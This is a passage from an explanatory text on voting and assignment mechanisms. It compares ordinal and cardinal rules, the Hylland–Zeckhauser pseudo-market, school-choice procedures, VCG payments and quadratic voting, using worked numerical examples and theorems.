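This small sacrifice is enough to make honesty possible. Under the efficient rule, a voter who values B at 1 is sure to get it. Under the simpler rule, that voter gets their worst alternative about 9% of the time. Incentive compatibility fixes the gap in expected utility between voters with different values, so lowering this voter's utility also lowers what the rule must provide at every other value. The combined probability that A and C must receive falls from 2/3 to just over 1/2, which leaves enough probability for B.

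The simpler rule also adjusts the choice between A and C so that voters report their values honestly. If both voters report values above 0.087 but too low for B to win, a coin toss decides between A and C. But if one voter reports 0.5 and the other reports less than 0.087, the first voter's favourite wins about 97% of the time.

The loss would be larger if people could refuse to take part. In the corresponding problem where two people pay for a public good with money and either may opt out, the best rule provides the good only if their values add up to more than 1.25. This rule loses about 2.2% of the efficient welfare. Voters who must accept the outcome can be left with their worst alternative, so the designer has more rules to choose from.

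Börgers and Postl repeated the calculation for 100 distributions of values, keeping the weights equal, and the loss was always below 0.025%. With unequal weights, it rose to as much as about 5%. The second-best rule must then sometimes select C, although A would be better by the designer's weighting, because voter 2 needs some chance of C to give up in exchange for B. When voter 1 has nearly all the weight, the loss shrinks again because the compromise is seldom worth choosing.

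These losses are also small compared with the gain over an ordinal rule. The rankings are already known, so a ranking ballot would add no information. With all values equally likely, the expected total is 1 whichever alternative an ordinal rule selects. The efficient rule yields 7/6, or about 1.167. The second-best rule falls short by less than 0.0002, so it captures about 99.9% of the possible gain from intensities.

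Much of this success comes from knowing the rankings, though, rather than the odds. Consider a rule that tosses a coin between A and C unless both voters say they prefer B to the coin toss. Each voter values the coin toss at 0.5, and neither can gain by lying about which they prefer, so the rule is strategy-proof. Hylland's theorem does not exclude it because each voter can have only one ranking. Both voters value B above 0.5 a quarter of the time, and B's total then averages 1.5, so the rule's expected total is 1.125, compared with 1 for the coin toss alone. This increase is three quarters of the possible gain, and the designer can achieve it without knowing the odds.

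### A ranking and one extra mark

In most votes the designer doesn't know the rankings either. Kim works through an example with two voters and three alternatives in which all six rankings are equally likely for each voter. Voters again value their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely for the second choice. Each voter's ranking and values are independent of the other voter's.

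The best ordinal rule gives each place on the ballot a score equal to the average utility of an alternative in that place. Here the scores are 1, 1/2 and 0, so the rule is the Borda count. If second choices were worth 2/3 on average, they would score 2/3 instead. The designer can thus use general knowledge about intensities to choose a rule, even when voters report only rankings. *Optimal Voting Rules* makes the same point about statistical information.

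The Borda count is Bayesian incentive compatible in this example, although it is not strategy-proof. Since all rankings are equally likely, a voter has no reason to expect the other ballot to favour any particular alternative, and so does best by giving the highest score to their favourite and the next highest to their second choice.

Honesty would no longer be best if some alternatives were more popular than others. Suppose voter 1 ranks the alternatives A, B, C and values B at 0.9, while voter 2 almost certainly ranks A last and is equally likely to put B or C first. If voter 2's ranking is C, B, A, an honest ranking leads to a three-way tie, worth about 0.63 to voter 1, while ranking B first makes B win, which is worth 0.9. If voter 2's ranking is B, C, A, then B wins either way. Voter 1 should therefore rank B first.

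With all rankings equally likely, the Borda count gives an expected total utility of 114/72, or about 1.583. Suppose again that voter 1's ranking is A, B, C. Intensities can improve the outcome only if voter 2 ranks the alternatives B, A, C or C, B, A. For the other four rankings, the Borda winner has the highest total utility however much the voters value their second choices.

Kim's cardinal rule asks each voter to rank the alternatives and mark their second choice "high" if it is worth more than 1/√2 (about 0.707) or "low" if it is worth less. A second choice marked "high" scores 0.854 and one marked "low" scores 0.354, which are the average values of a second choice in the two groups. The alternative with the highest total wins, with ties settled by lot. The table shows the results when voter 1 ranks the alternatives A, B, C. Where it lists several alternatives, each is equally likely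 to win.

| Voter 2's ballot | Borda count | Voter 1 marks high | Voter 1 marks low |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, high | A or B | A or B | A |
| B, A, C, low | A or B | B | A or B |
| C, B, A, high | A, B or C | B | B |
| C, B, A, low | A, B or C | B | A or C |

If the voters disagree about whether A or B is better, the rule favours the second choice of whichever voter values their second choice more. If their rankings are opposed, it selects the compromise unless both voters rate it low. Expected total utility rises to 117/72, or 1.625.

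The effect of voter 1 marking "high" instead of "low" depends on voter 2's ballot. If voter 2 ranks the options B, A, C, half of the probability moves from A to B, whichever mark voter 2 makes. If voter 2 ranks them C, B, A and marks "low", B replaces a coin toss between A and C. Across all of voter 2's possible ballots, B's chance rises by 20.1 percentage points, of which 14.2 come from A and 5.9 from C. The change benefits voter 1 only if B is worth more than 14.2/20.1, or 0.707, so voters on either side of that threshold want to mark their ballots honestly.

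Some voters will misreport if the threshold is in the wrong place. If it were 0.6, with the scores adjusted to match, the exchange would be worthwhile only for voters who valued their second choice above 0.727. Those with values between 0.6 and 0.727 would mark "low" when they should mark "high". In general, with a threshold of β, a voter is indifferent between the two marks if their second choice is worth (1 + β)/(1 + 2β), which equals β only when β² = 1/2.

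If the rule could add up true utilities, the average totals for voter 2's six possible rankings would be 2, 2, 5/3, 3/2, 3/2 and 7/6. Their mean, 118/72, is the most that honest intensities could achieve. Kim's rule therefore achieves three quarters of what intensities could add to the Borda count, though Kim does not make this comparison.

The rule that adds up reported utilities would not achieve 118/72 in practice. Suppose voter 1 values B at v but reports r, while voter 2 is honest. For each of the two rankings where intensities matter, B wins with probability r. If B loses, voter 1 gets A when voter 2's ranking is B, A, C, and a coin toss between A and C when it is C, B, A. Voter 1's combined expected utility over the two rankings is

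2rv + 1.5(1 − r).

This rises with r if v is above 3/4 and falls if v is below it, so voter 1 should report 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Only a voter with v exactly 3/4 has no reason to lie. A ballot with finer distinctions would give voters more ways to exaggerate, whereas Kim's threshold leaves them only a choice they are willing to make honestly.

The gain over the Borda count is modest, about 2.6%. Picking an alternative at random would yield an expected welfare of 72/72. Using the rankings alone adds 42/72, and the extra mark adds another 3/72.

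The ballot is not much harder to use than an ordinary one. Kim notes that the rule belongs to a family that Roger Myerson studied in 2002, in which voters give 1 point to one alternative, 0 to another, and one of two permitted scores to the third. In approval voting the two scores are 0 and 1, while in the Borda count both are 1/2. Kim also reports that Giles and Postl found numerically in 2012 that a well-chosen member of the family yields higher welfare than plurality, Borda or approval voting.

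A drawback of dividing voters at a threshold is that a small difference in preferences can cause a large difference in the chance of winning. A second choice valued at 0.71 is 20 percentage points more likely to win than one valued at 0.70. The continuity conditions of Ehlers and colleagues exclude such jumps.

### How general the gain is

Kim's general result is as follows:

*Let there be at least three alternatives, all alike before preferences are known, and at least five voters, whose utilities are independent and follow the same distribution. Then some Bayesian incentive compatible cardinal rule yields higher expected utilitarian welfare than every ordinal rule.*

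The minimum of five voters comes from the 2013 version of the paper. That version also covers two voters, and four or more, if the average value of a second choice is no higher than the midpoint between the average values of a first and a third choice. It does not cover three voters. The published article, *Ordinal versus cardinal voting rules* (Kim 2017), keeps the conclusion that a cardinal rule can outperform every ordinal one and adds numerical findings about the best incentive compatible cardinal rules.

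For three alternatives, the proof looks for a threshold at which a voter is indifferent between the two marks. If the threshold is close to 0, a voter at the threshold considers the second choice almost worthless, so marking it high would only reduce their favourite's chance of winning. If the threshold is close to 1, that voter likes the second choice almost as much as the favourite, so marking it high helps by making the worst alternative less likely to win. The gain and the loss balance somewhere between these extremes, unless the outcome jumps as the threshold moves and skips the point of exact balance. In that case, Kim mixes two ways of breaking ties to make the gain and the loss equal.

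The resulting rule maximises expected welfare using both the rankings and the marks, so it cannot do worse than the best ordinal rule. It does strictly better because the marks sometimes change the winner.

The theorem doesn't quantify the improvement. For more than three alternatives, the rule in Kim's proof uses the marks only if all voters have the same three alternatives at the top of their rankings, in any order. Otherwise it applies the best ordinal rule. With five voters and four alternatives, the voters share their top three in only one in 256 elections on average, and with ten alternatives, in about one in 207 million. Other rules might use intensities more often, but Kim considers the best such rule difficult to derive analytically.

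The assumption that the alternatives are alike in advance is also strong. It excludes any election with a known front-runner, and the earlier example with an unpopular alternative shows that even the Borda count can fail to keep voters honest when the assumption fails.

### Equal votes and unequal stakes

With only two alternatives, intensities add nothing to expected welfare if preferences are independent and the designer may give voters different weights. But many organisations must count every ballot equally. Azrieli and colleagues give the example of a homeowners' association whose members vote on projects such as renovating a pool. Some members usually have much more at stake than others, but the rules require equal treatment and forbid payments between members.

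Azrieli and colleagues prove that with two voters, no cardinal rule improves on the best ordinal rule, because equal treatment limits how much influence either voter can have. Under that ordinal rule, the association adopts a project either when at least one voter supports it or only when both do, depending on the stakes.

Suppose each voter is equally likely to support or oppose the project. Under incentive compatibility, voter 2's average chance of getting it depends only on which side voter 2 reports, not on the reported intensity. We can therefore replace voter 2's reports with ones that follow the same odds as voter 1's without changing those averages. Because the rule ignores who cast which ballot, cases in which the voters disagree then contribute equally to the project's chance whether voter 2 supports or opposes it. Only the cases in which they agree can make a difference, and they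 make the project at most 50 percentage points more likely when voter 2 supports it than when voter 2 opposes it. Both ordinal rules already give each voter that much influence.

This limit no longer holds with three voters. In the earlier example, two high-stakes voters each gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, while the third gains or loses 1. Unanimity is the best ordinal rule with equal votes, and it yields expected welfare of 21/8. A cardinal rule that also adopts the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1 yields 5.

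The table compares each voter's average chance of getting the reform, and what each voter contributes to expected welfare, under the two rules.

| Rule and voter | Chance after supporting | Chance after opposing | Contribution to welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, each high-stakes voter | 25% | 0% | 1.25 |
| Unanimity, third voter | 25% | 0% | 0.125 |
| Cardinal rule, each high-stakes voter | 50% | 0% | 2.5 |
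| Cardinal rule, third voter | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Under the cardinal rule, voter 1 gains nothing by reporting a false intensity. Suppose voter 1 would gain 10 from the reform. If voter 1 reports this honestly, the reform passes whenever voter 2 also reports 10. If voter 1 reports 1 instead, the reform fails when the others report 10 and −1, but it now passes when they report −100 and 1, because the rule also adopts the reform at reports of 1, 1 and −100. These two cases are equally likely, so voter 1 has a 50% chance of getting the reform with either report.

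The third voter cannot gain from a false report either, because exactly one of the four equally likely combinations of the other two reports leads to adoption, whatever the third voter reports. Adoption requires both other voters to report 10 if the third reports 10, 1 or −1, and to report −100 if the third reports −100.

The cardinal rule's advantage over ordinal voting grows with the stakes. If the high-stakes voters' gains increase, and their losses increase enough for unanimity to remain the best ordinal rule, the cardinal rule can yield nearly twice as much welfare as unanimity. Azrieli and colleagues report that the ratio can be even higher with more than three voters.

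The rule treats voters equally only in form, since the third voter's ballot has no effect on the reform's average chance of adoption. An association that requires equal votes to give its members equal influence would not welcome this. The rule also violates unanimity, because it adopts the reform when all three voters report a loss of 100. That combination never arises if the third voter can only gain or lose 1. But the general theorem assumes that every voter has some chance of having each possible value, so the improved rule would occasionally adopt a reform that all three voters strongly oppose.

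## Assigning separate goods to each person

The rules so far select one alternative for everybody. When a school district assigns places or a manager assigns shifts, each person receives a different item and usually cares only about their own. An alternative is a list of who gets what, and people are indifferent among lists that give them the same item. Hylland's theorem assumes that voters can hold any preferences, so it does not cover this case.

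Intensities can matter more when assigning separate goods than in a vote. If all voters have the same ranking, their common favourite should win however strongly they prefer it. But when people rank separate items the same way, they all want the same one, and their rankings don't help decide who should get it. People can also trade chances of getting different items without affecting anyone else, whereas in a vote any shift of probability from one option to another affects everyone.

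### Same ranking, different intensities

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, give an example with three people and three items, shown here with normalised utilities:

| | A | B | C | Expected utility, equal chances | Expected utility, after a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.5 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.5 |
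| Person 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An ordinal rule that treats people alike must give all three the same lottery, since their rankings are identical. Each item goes to exactly one person, so everyone has a one-third chance of each. But person 3 would give up any chance of A to be sure of B, and the other two hardly care about B. If person 3 takes B and the others toss a coin for A, all three are better off.

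The usual ordinal rule is random priority, which puts people in a random order and lets each in turn take their favourite remaining item. It is strategy-proof, and after the draw no swap of items can make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The rule can still be wasteful, but this shows only before the draw, when people hold chances instead of items. Economists call an assignment rule ex ante efficient if no other set of lotteries would make someone better off and nobody worse off, given people's actual utilities.

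### A market for chances

Hylland and Zeckhauser's solution is a pseudo-market. Each person receives a budget of 1 in artificial money, which is worthless outside the assignment. Each item has a price, and a 50% chance of getting it costs half as much. People report their utilities, and a central program buys each of them the best lottery they can afford. It adjusts the prices until demand for each item matches the number of places, and Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that such prices always exist.

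In the example, the prices are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Persons 1 and 2 each spend their budget on a 50% chance of A and take the remaining 50% chance in C, which is free. This lottery is worth 0.5 to them, compared with 0.1 for B. Person 3 could buy the same lottery but prefers B for certain, which is worth 0.8. These purchases use up every item exactly and produce the trade in the table.

Nobody envies anyone else's lottery, because everyone has the same budget and could have bought it. The result is also ex ante efficient. Suppose another assignment made someone better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded the new lottery, so it costs more than their old one. Total spending is unchanged because the items are the same, so somebody else's new lottery must cost less than their old one. The program always buys the cheapest of a person's best lotteries,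 so the cheaper lottery must be worse for them, which contradicts the assumption that nobody is worse off.

A larger example by Hylland and Zeckhauser has 21 people and three positions, A, B and C, with seven places each. The prices are 10/7 for A, 8/7 for B and 0 for C. Six people prefer A to B and B to C. The one who values B at 0.86 buys a 7/8 chance of it, while the other five, who value B at 0.71 or less, each buy a 7/10 chance of A.

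### Lying to change the prices

At fixed prices, a false report only makes the program buy the wrong lottery, but a lie can benefit the person who tells it if it changes the prices. Suppose three people all value A at 1 and C at 0, but value B at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. If everyone is honest, A costs 1.875 and B costs 1.125. Person 1 spends the whole budget on B and person 3 spends it on A. Person 2, who is indifferent between the two at these prices, gets the remaining 47% chance of A and 11% chance of B, worth 0.533.

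Hylland and Zeckhauser calculate that person 2 does best by reporting a value of about 0.775 for B instead of 0.6. This raises B's price to 1.31 and lowers A's to 1.69. Person 1 can now afford only a 76% chance of B instead of 89%, so person 2's chance of B rises to 24%. Person 2's chance of A falls to 41%, and the new lottery is worth 0.550 to person 2.

These gains from lying tend to disappear as the number of people grows. Hylland and Zeckhauser extend the example to 81 people competing for 27 places of each kind, with values for B ranging from 0.9 to 0.1. The person who values B at 0.6 can still move the prices slightly, but any lie now leaves that person worse off. Under score voting, by contrast, exaggerating the value of one's favourite never hurts, however many people vote. In the pseudo-market it can hurt, because money spent on chances of one item can't be spent on chances of another.

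The pseudo-market also has practical difficulties. Several sets of prices may balance supply and demand, and people may disagree about which is best. *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that even finding approximately balanced prices belongs to a class of problems that probably have no fast general algorithms.

### Zhou's theorem

The incentive to lie in small groups is not a flaw that better design could remove. Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved an impossibility theorem:

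*Let there be at least three people and equally many items, one for each person. No rule is strategy-proof, ex ante efficient and symmetric, where symmetric means that people with the same utilities get the same expected utility.*

Each pair of these conditions is compatible, as three rules show:

| Rule | Strategy-proof | Ex ante efficient | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | Yes | No | Yes |
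| Choosing in a fixed order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pseudo-market | No | Yes | Yes |

Random priority meets all three conditions when there are only two people and two items, because once a person has ranked two items, they have nothing left to report except scale.

Asking for less detail about intensities does not remove the conflict. In *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* (Gerasimou, 2026), people rank the improvements from one item to another without putting numbers on them. An extended version of random priority gives a contested item to the person who ranks that improvement higher, but people no longer have a reason to report those rankings honestly.

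Without lotteries, a strategy-proof rule can use a person's intensities only to decide what others get, because it can use them only where that person is indifferent. Pycia and Ünver (2025) prove that if no group can gain by lying together, the rule must be ordinal, so it cannot use intensities even for this.

### A truthful rule that uses intensities

Zhou's theorem still allows a rule that is strategy-proof, symmetric and only approximately efficient. *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) constructs one that uses people's full utilities. It compares the rule with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over receiving a random item. In the three-person example above, the Nash solution gives the same lotteries as the pseudo-market. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same number does not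 change the solution, so different people's utilities don't need a common scale.

A rule's score is the largest factor by which anyone's expected utility falls short of what they would get under the Nash bargaining solution. Abebe and colleagues prove that with n people, every ordinal rule, truthful or not, can fall short by a factor of at least n − 1. Suppose 101 people need flats, and 100 of them have the same favourite. Each of the 100 has a different second choice and values all other flats at 0. For 99 of them the second choice is almost as good as the favourite, but for one it is almost worthless. The 101st person values the popular flat at 0 and all the others equally.

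The rankings do not show which of the 100 people has no good substitute for the popular flat. Under any ordinal rule, at least one of them has at most a 1% chance of getting it, and that could be the person who needs it. The Nash bargaining solution gives that person the flat with near certainty, and the others lose little.

The truthful rule builds on an earlier one that makes people pay for the inconvenience they cause by giving up part of their chances. Let uᵢ be person i's gain under the solution that maximises the product of gains, and let Rᵢ be the product of the others' gains under the best solution without person i. The earlier rule gives person i only a fraction fᵢ of their lottery, where

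fᵢ = (product of the others' gains when i is present) / Rᵢ.

Person i's expected gain is then

fᵢ × uᵢ = (product of everyone's gains) / Rᵢ.

Person i's report cannot affect Rᵢ, so person i wants the product in the numerator to be as large as possible. The rule maximises this product if it has person i's true utilities, so person i does best by reporting them truthfully. The fraction fᵢ is always at least 1/e, or about 37%.

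Under this rule, however, people sometimes end up with nothing while items stand empty, which is unacceptable for housing. Abebe and colleagues solve this by random sampling:

1. Draw half of the people at random and apply the earlier rule to them, using all the items still available.
2. Give each of them half of the resulting chances, and make up the rest with a random item.
3. Repeat the procedure for the other people with whatever remains. Once fewer than four people are left, divide the remaining chances equally among them.

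Drawing only half of the people leaves enough items to top up everyone's chances. A person's report has no effect until that person is drawn, and the reasoning about fᵢ applies from then on, so the procedure is strategy-proof.

The rule is truthful, but it guarantees each person only 1/(4eρ) of their utility under the Nash bargaining solution. One factor of 2 accounts for the chance of not being in the first half, the other for the halving of chances, and e for the part that people give up. The factor ρ allows for the possibility that someone does worse under the Nash bargaining solution when competitors leave. In an example by Abebe and colleagues, person 2 gets an item worth 2 with certainty, while person 3 takes an item that person 2 values at 1. If person 3 leaves, that item becomes available to person 2, who now has to share the better one with person 1 and ends up with 1.5.

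In the worst case, ρ grows with n, though more slowly than any power of n, so the guaranteed share is not constant. The guarantee beats every ordinal rule in very large groups, but with the constants in the proof, this is certain only for groups of about 6,000 or more. Abebe and colleagues found no case with ρ above 1 in their experiments, and at ρ = 1 the guaranteed share is about 9%. They left open whether any truthful rule can guarantee a constant share.

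A designer who tolerates some lying can get closer to the benchmark. *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets* (2024) shows that, under a rule based on Nash bargaining, nobody can more than double their utility by misreporting.

The comparison also depends on judging a rule by its worst-treated person. Abebe and colleagues cite results that instead use total utility, with each person's utilities scaled to add up to 1. By that measure, random priority can fall short of the optimum by a factor of order √n, and no rule, even one that uses intensities, does better by more than a constant factor.

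### School places

School districts cannot use prices to decide who gets into a popular school, so many use lotteries. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, note that a lottery may admit students who only slightly prefer the school and exclude others who want it badly.

Much of the debate concerns two procedures, the Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance. Under the Boston mechanism, each school first admits students who listed it first, then those who listed it second if places remain, and so on. A student who lists a popular school first and is rejected can therefore miss a place at their second choice that they would have got by listing it first. Under deferred acceptance, students apply to their favourite school, which provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice and can displace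 students whom that school is holding. Listing a popular school first therefore doesn't reduce a student's chances elsewhere, so deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students.

This trade-off lets the Boston mechanism respond to intensities, even though families submit only rankings. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009) gives an example with three students and three schools with one place each. Two students have utilities of (0.8, 0.2, 0) for the three schools, and the third has (0.6, 0.4, 0). Deferred acceptance with random tie-breaking gives each student an equal chance at every school, for an expected utility of 1/3. Under the Boston mechanism, the third student lists the second school first and is certain to get it, while the other two have equal chances of getting the first or third school. All three then have an expected utility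 of 0.4.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda prove that no student does worse under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance if all students rank the schools the same way, schools have no priorities, and students with the same utilities use the same strategy in equilibrium. A student could always copy the average mix of lists that the others submit and get the average chances of admission. These are the same as the chances under deferred acceptance, so the student's best list must do at least as well.

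The result assumes that families choose their lists well. In a version of the example with two places at each school and two students of each type, one of each pair is naive and reports the true ranking. The naive student with utilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) gets 0.32, slightly less than the 1/3 from deferred acceptance. The naive students of the other type gain, getting 0.36, because the strategic student who lists the second school first leaves them a better chance at the popular school. But when schools have strict priorities and strategic families know everything about the others, a family that becomes strategic never helps other families and may harm them.

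Troyan found in 2012 that with priorities, the Boston mechanism no longer makes every type of student at least as well off, but it still does better when welfare is judged before students know their type.

Boston itself gave up the mechanism after a vote in July 2005. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) found that up to a fifth of applicants had listed two oversubscribed schools first and second, which wasted their second choice, though some may have reasonably expected one of the schools to have room. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, surveyed families and found that they often misjudged their chances of admission. Given those errors, switching to deferred acceptance would raise welfare, whereas a model that assumed accurate beliefs would predict the opposite. Wang (2018) also estimated higher average welfare under deferred acceptance,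 and found that procedures more open to manipulation hurt students from poorer districts.

Data from Barcelona suggest the opposite. In *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell estimate that replacing the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance would lower average welfare by the equivalent of 1,020 euros. Replacing Boston with top trading cycles, under which students in effect trade their priorities, would instead raise average welfare by 460 euros. Top trading cycles is ordinal and strategy-proof, so these estimates are evidence against deferred acceptance more than against ordinal rules in general.

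Other studies examine how much intensities could improve assignments. *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) found that deferred acceptance in New York achieves 80% of the possible gain over sending children to neighbourhood schools. Any better rule, whether ordinal or cardinal, could add at most the remaining 20%.

Eraslan, Fox and He (2026), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, compared cardinal and ordinal assignment for 898 students and 11 schools in Seattle, using intensities inferred from families' choices. Their ordinal benchmark is probabilistic serial, under which all students build up chances of their favourite available school at the same rate until its places run out. Maximising total utility, subject only to the number of places, would raise average welfare by 0.053 over this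 benchmark, which is like moving 5.3 percentage points of probability from the average student's worst school to their best.

Requiring that no student prefer another's lottery preserves 79% of that gain. In the best pseudo-market results that Eraslan and colleagues found, where everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, average welfare rises by only 0.002.

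## The case for help at a price: payments, quotas and vote budgets

In the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, a strong claim on one item leaves less of a participant's budget for the others. A vote on a single issue has no other items, so voters can make a strong claim only by giving up chances of winning that same vote, as they do under the quadratic lottery. In Börgers and Postl's example, voters do not have enough of those chances to give up. Designers have therefore looked for something outside the decision that voters can give up, either real money or influence over other decisions.

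### Paying for the loss to others

Three shop owners must choose between keeping the parking spaces on their street (A) and replacing them with trees (B). Owner 1 would pay up to $100 to get B instead of A. Owners 2 and 3 would pay up to $30 and $40 to get A. Majority voting selects A, although B is worth more in total.

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism between 1961 and 1973. It selects the alternative with the greatest total reported value and charges each voter the loss their report causes the others. Here B wins by 100 to 70. Without owner 1, A would win and be worth $70 to the other two, so owner 1 pays $70 and keeps a net gain of $30. The others pay nothing, because neither of their reports changes the result.

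Nobody can gain by lying. If owner 1 reports $1,000, owner 1 still pays $70, and a report below $70 would only make A win. Owner 2 could make A win by reporting more than $60, but would then pay $60 (the $100 that B is worth to owner 1 minus the $40 that A is worth to owner 3) for an improvement worth $30.

The same reasoning works for any number of voters and alternatives. Let vᵢ(x) be the money value of alternative x to voter i, let x* be the alternative selected, and let Mᵢ be the highest total value the others could get if voter i were absent. Voter i pays

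Mᵢ − (the others' total value from x*),

which leaves voter i with

vᵢ(x*) + (the others' total value from x*) − Mᵢ.

The first two terms add up to the group's total value from x*. Voter i's report cannot affect Mᵢ, so voter i wants this total to be as large as possible. An honest report makes the rule maximise it, whatever the others report. VCG is therefore strategy-proof and selects the alternative with the greatest utilitarian welfare, measured in money.

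VCG is fully strategy-proof without contradicting the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem assumes that voters may rank the possible outcomes in any order and VCG does not. With payments, an outcome consists of an alternative and each voter's payment. VCG assumes that every voter prefers to pay less, does not care what the others pay, and values a dollar the same whichever alternative wins. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear.

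### Which rules payments make truthful

Payments do not make every use of intensities truthful. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 which rules they can support, and Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, describe the result as the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for quasi-linear preferences. For rules that do not use chance, it runs:

*Let there be at least three alternatives, let voters attach any money values to them, and let every alternative win for some combination of values. If payments can make a rule strategy-proof, then there are weights λ₁ to λₙ, none negative and not all zero, and a constant κ(x) for each alternative, such that the rule always selects an alternative with the highest value of λ₁v₁(x) + … + λₙvₙ(x) − κ(x).*

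With equal weights and no constants, this is the rule that VCG uses. The constants let a city require, for instance, that a new road beat the other alternatives by its construction cost. A dictatorship gives all the weight to one voter. The theorem excludes rules that use intensities in other ways, such as choosing the alternative whose least satisfied voter has the highest value.

The theorem depends on both the number of alternatives and the range of values. Marchant and Mishra, in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives*, note that it fails with only two alternatives. Majority voting is a counterexample. It is strategy-proof without payments, but it lets two voters with tiny gains outvote one with a huge loss, which no fixed weights and constants could reproduce for all values.

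Mishra and Sen give an example in which two voters value each of three alternatives, A, B and C, at between 0 and 1. The rule selects C whenever voter 1 prefers C to B by at least 0.5 and voter 2 prefers B to C by at least 0.5. Otherwise it selects the alternative with the highest total value, after subtracting 1.5 from A's total. If voter 1 values B at 0.1 and C at 0.65, while voter 2 values them at 0.95 and 0.1, C wins even though its total is 0.75 and B's is 1.05. Payments can give voters reason to report truthfully under this rule, although it has no weights of the kind Roberts described. Mishra and Sen prove that if payments can do this for a rule that treats all alternatives alike, the rule must maximise a weighted sum of the voters' values, even when those values have limits.

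### What payments cost

If owner 1's $70 payment leaves the group, owner 1 ends up $30 better off than under A with no payments, while the other two are $30 and $40 worse off. Together, the three owners are $40 worse off than under an ordinary majority vote, even though VCG selected the better alternative.

Dividing the $70 between the other two owners would keep the money in the group but give them a reason to lie. If owner 2 reported $59 instead of $30, B would still win, by 100 to 99. Owner 1 would then pay $99, and owner 2's half would rise from $35 to $49.50.

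Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that payments can add up to zero under the weaker standard, where honesty need only be best on average, if voters' preferences are independent. Each voter receives the total value that the others can expect, given that voter's report. The others fund this payment, and no voter's contribution depends on their own report. To calculate the expected values, the designer must know how likely each preference is.

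Neither version guarantees that people will want to take part. Owners 2 and 3 would rather keep the parking spaces than submit to VCG. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives an example with a seller who values an object at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and a buyer who values it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. It cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that no mechanism, even with payments, can keep both honest, produce every worthwhile trade and leave both willing to take part.

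VCG is also open to collusion. Suppose owners 2 and 3 agree to report $101 each. A then wins by 202 to 100. If either of them were absent, A would still win by 101 to 100, so neither report changes the result on its own and neither owner pays anything. Exaggerating this much would be expensive for either owner acting alone.

The assumption about the value of money also fails easily, for example when a voter has a limited budget. Suppose a voter values A at $60, B at $40 and C at nothing, but has only $50 to spend. If B is free, the voter would pay $20 more for A. If B costs $35, the voter can pay only $15 more. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) show in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* that this dependence on B's price is the obstacle to adapting VCG. VCG can be adapted to some preferences that are not quasi-linear, as long as the extra amount a voter would pay for one alternative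 over another does not depend on the second one's price.

If even one type of preference without this property is possible alongside all the quasi-linear ones, dictatorship returns. Ma and colleagues consider strategy-proof rules that do not use chance, can select any alternative, never pay voters, and never leave an honest voter worse off than getting their worst alternative for free. The only such rules let one voter choose at prices fixed in advance. If slightly more varied preferences are possible, the result holds without the last two requirements. It does not apply to choices between two alternatives, because all preferences then have the property.

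### Votes that cost their square

Quadratic voting replaces VCG's calculated payments with a fixed price list. Voters buy votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The side with more votes wins.

Suppose a voter would gain u dollars if their side won instead of losing, and each extra vote raises their side's chance of winning by p. Buying v votes is then worth

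puv − v².

One more small unit of votes adds pu to the benefit and 2v to the cost, so the voter should keep buying until the two are equal, at

v = pu/2.

If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to intensity, and the side with the greater total utility wins. If p is 0.02, one of the three shop owners would buy 1 vote for B, and the other two would buy 0.3 and 0.4 votes for A.

Votes are proportional to intensity only if the cost of an additional vote is proportional to the number already bought, which makes the total cost quadratic. If every vote cost the same, a voter would buy either none or as many as possible, depending on whether pu exceeded the price. If v votes cost v³, a voter would buy √(pu/3), so someone with four times as much at stake would buy only twice as many.

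The money can stay within the group. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each voter's payment goes to the other voters in equal shares. A voter's refund then depends only on how many votes the others buy, so it does not affect how many votes that voter should buy.

### Large electorates

The derivation assumes that an extra vote is equally likely to matter for everyone. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, show that this is not exactly true when all voters choose their best number of votes, but that quadratic voting still works in a large electorate:

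*Let N voters draw their values independently from the same known distribution, which has a smooth, positive density on a bounded interval containing supporters and opponents. Let the outcome shift smoothly from one alternative to the other when the vote is nearly tied. Then, in every equilibrium in which voters with equal values buy equally many votes, the expected loss of efficiency tends to zero as N grows.*

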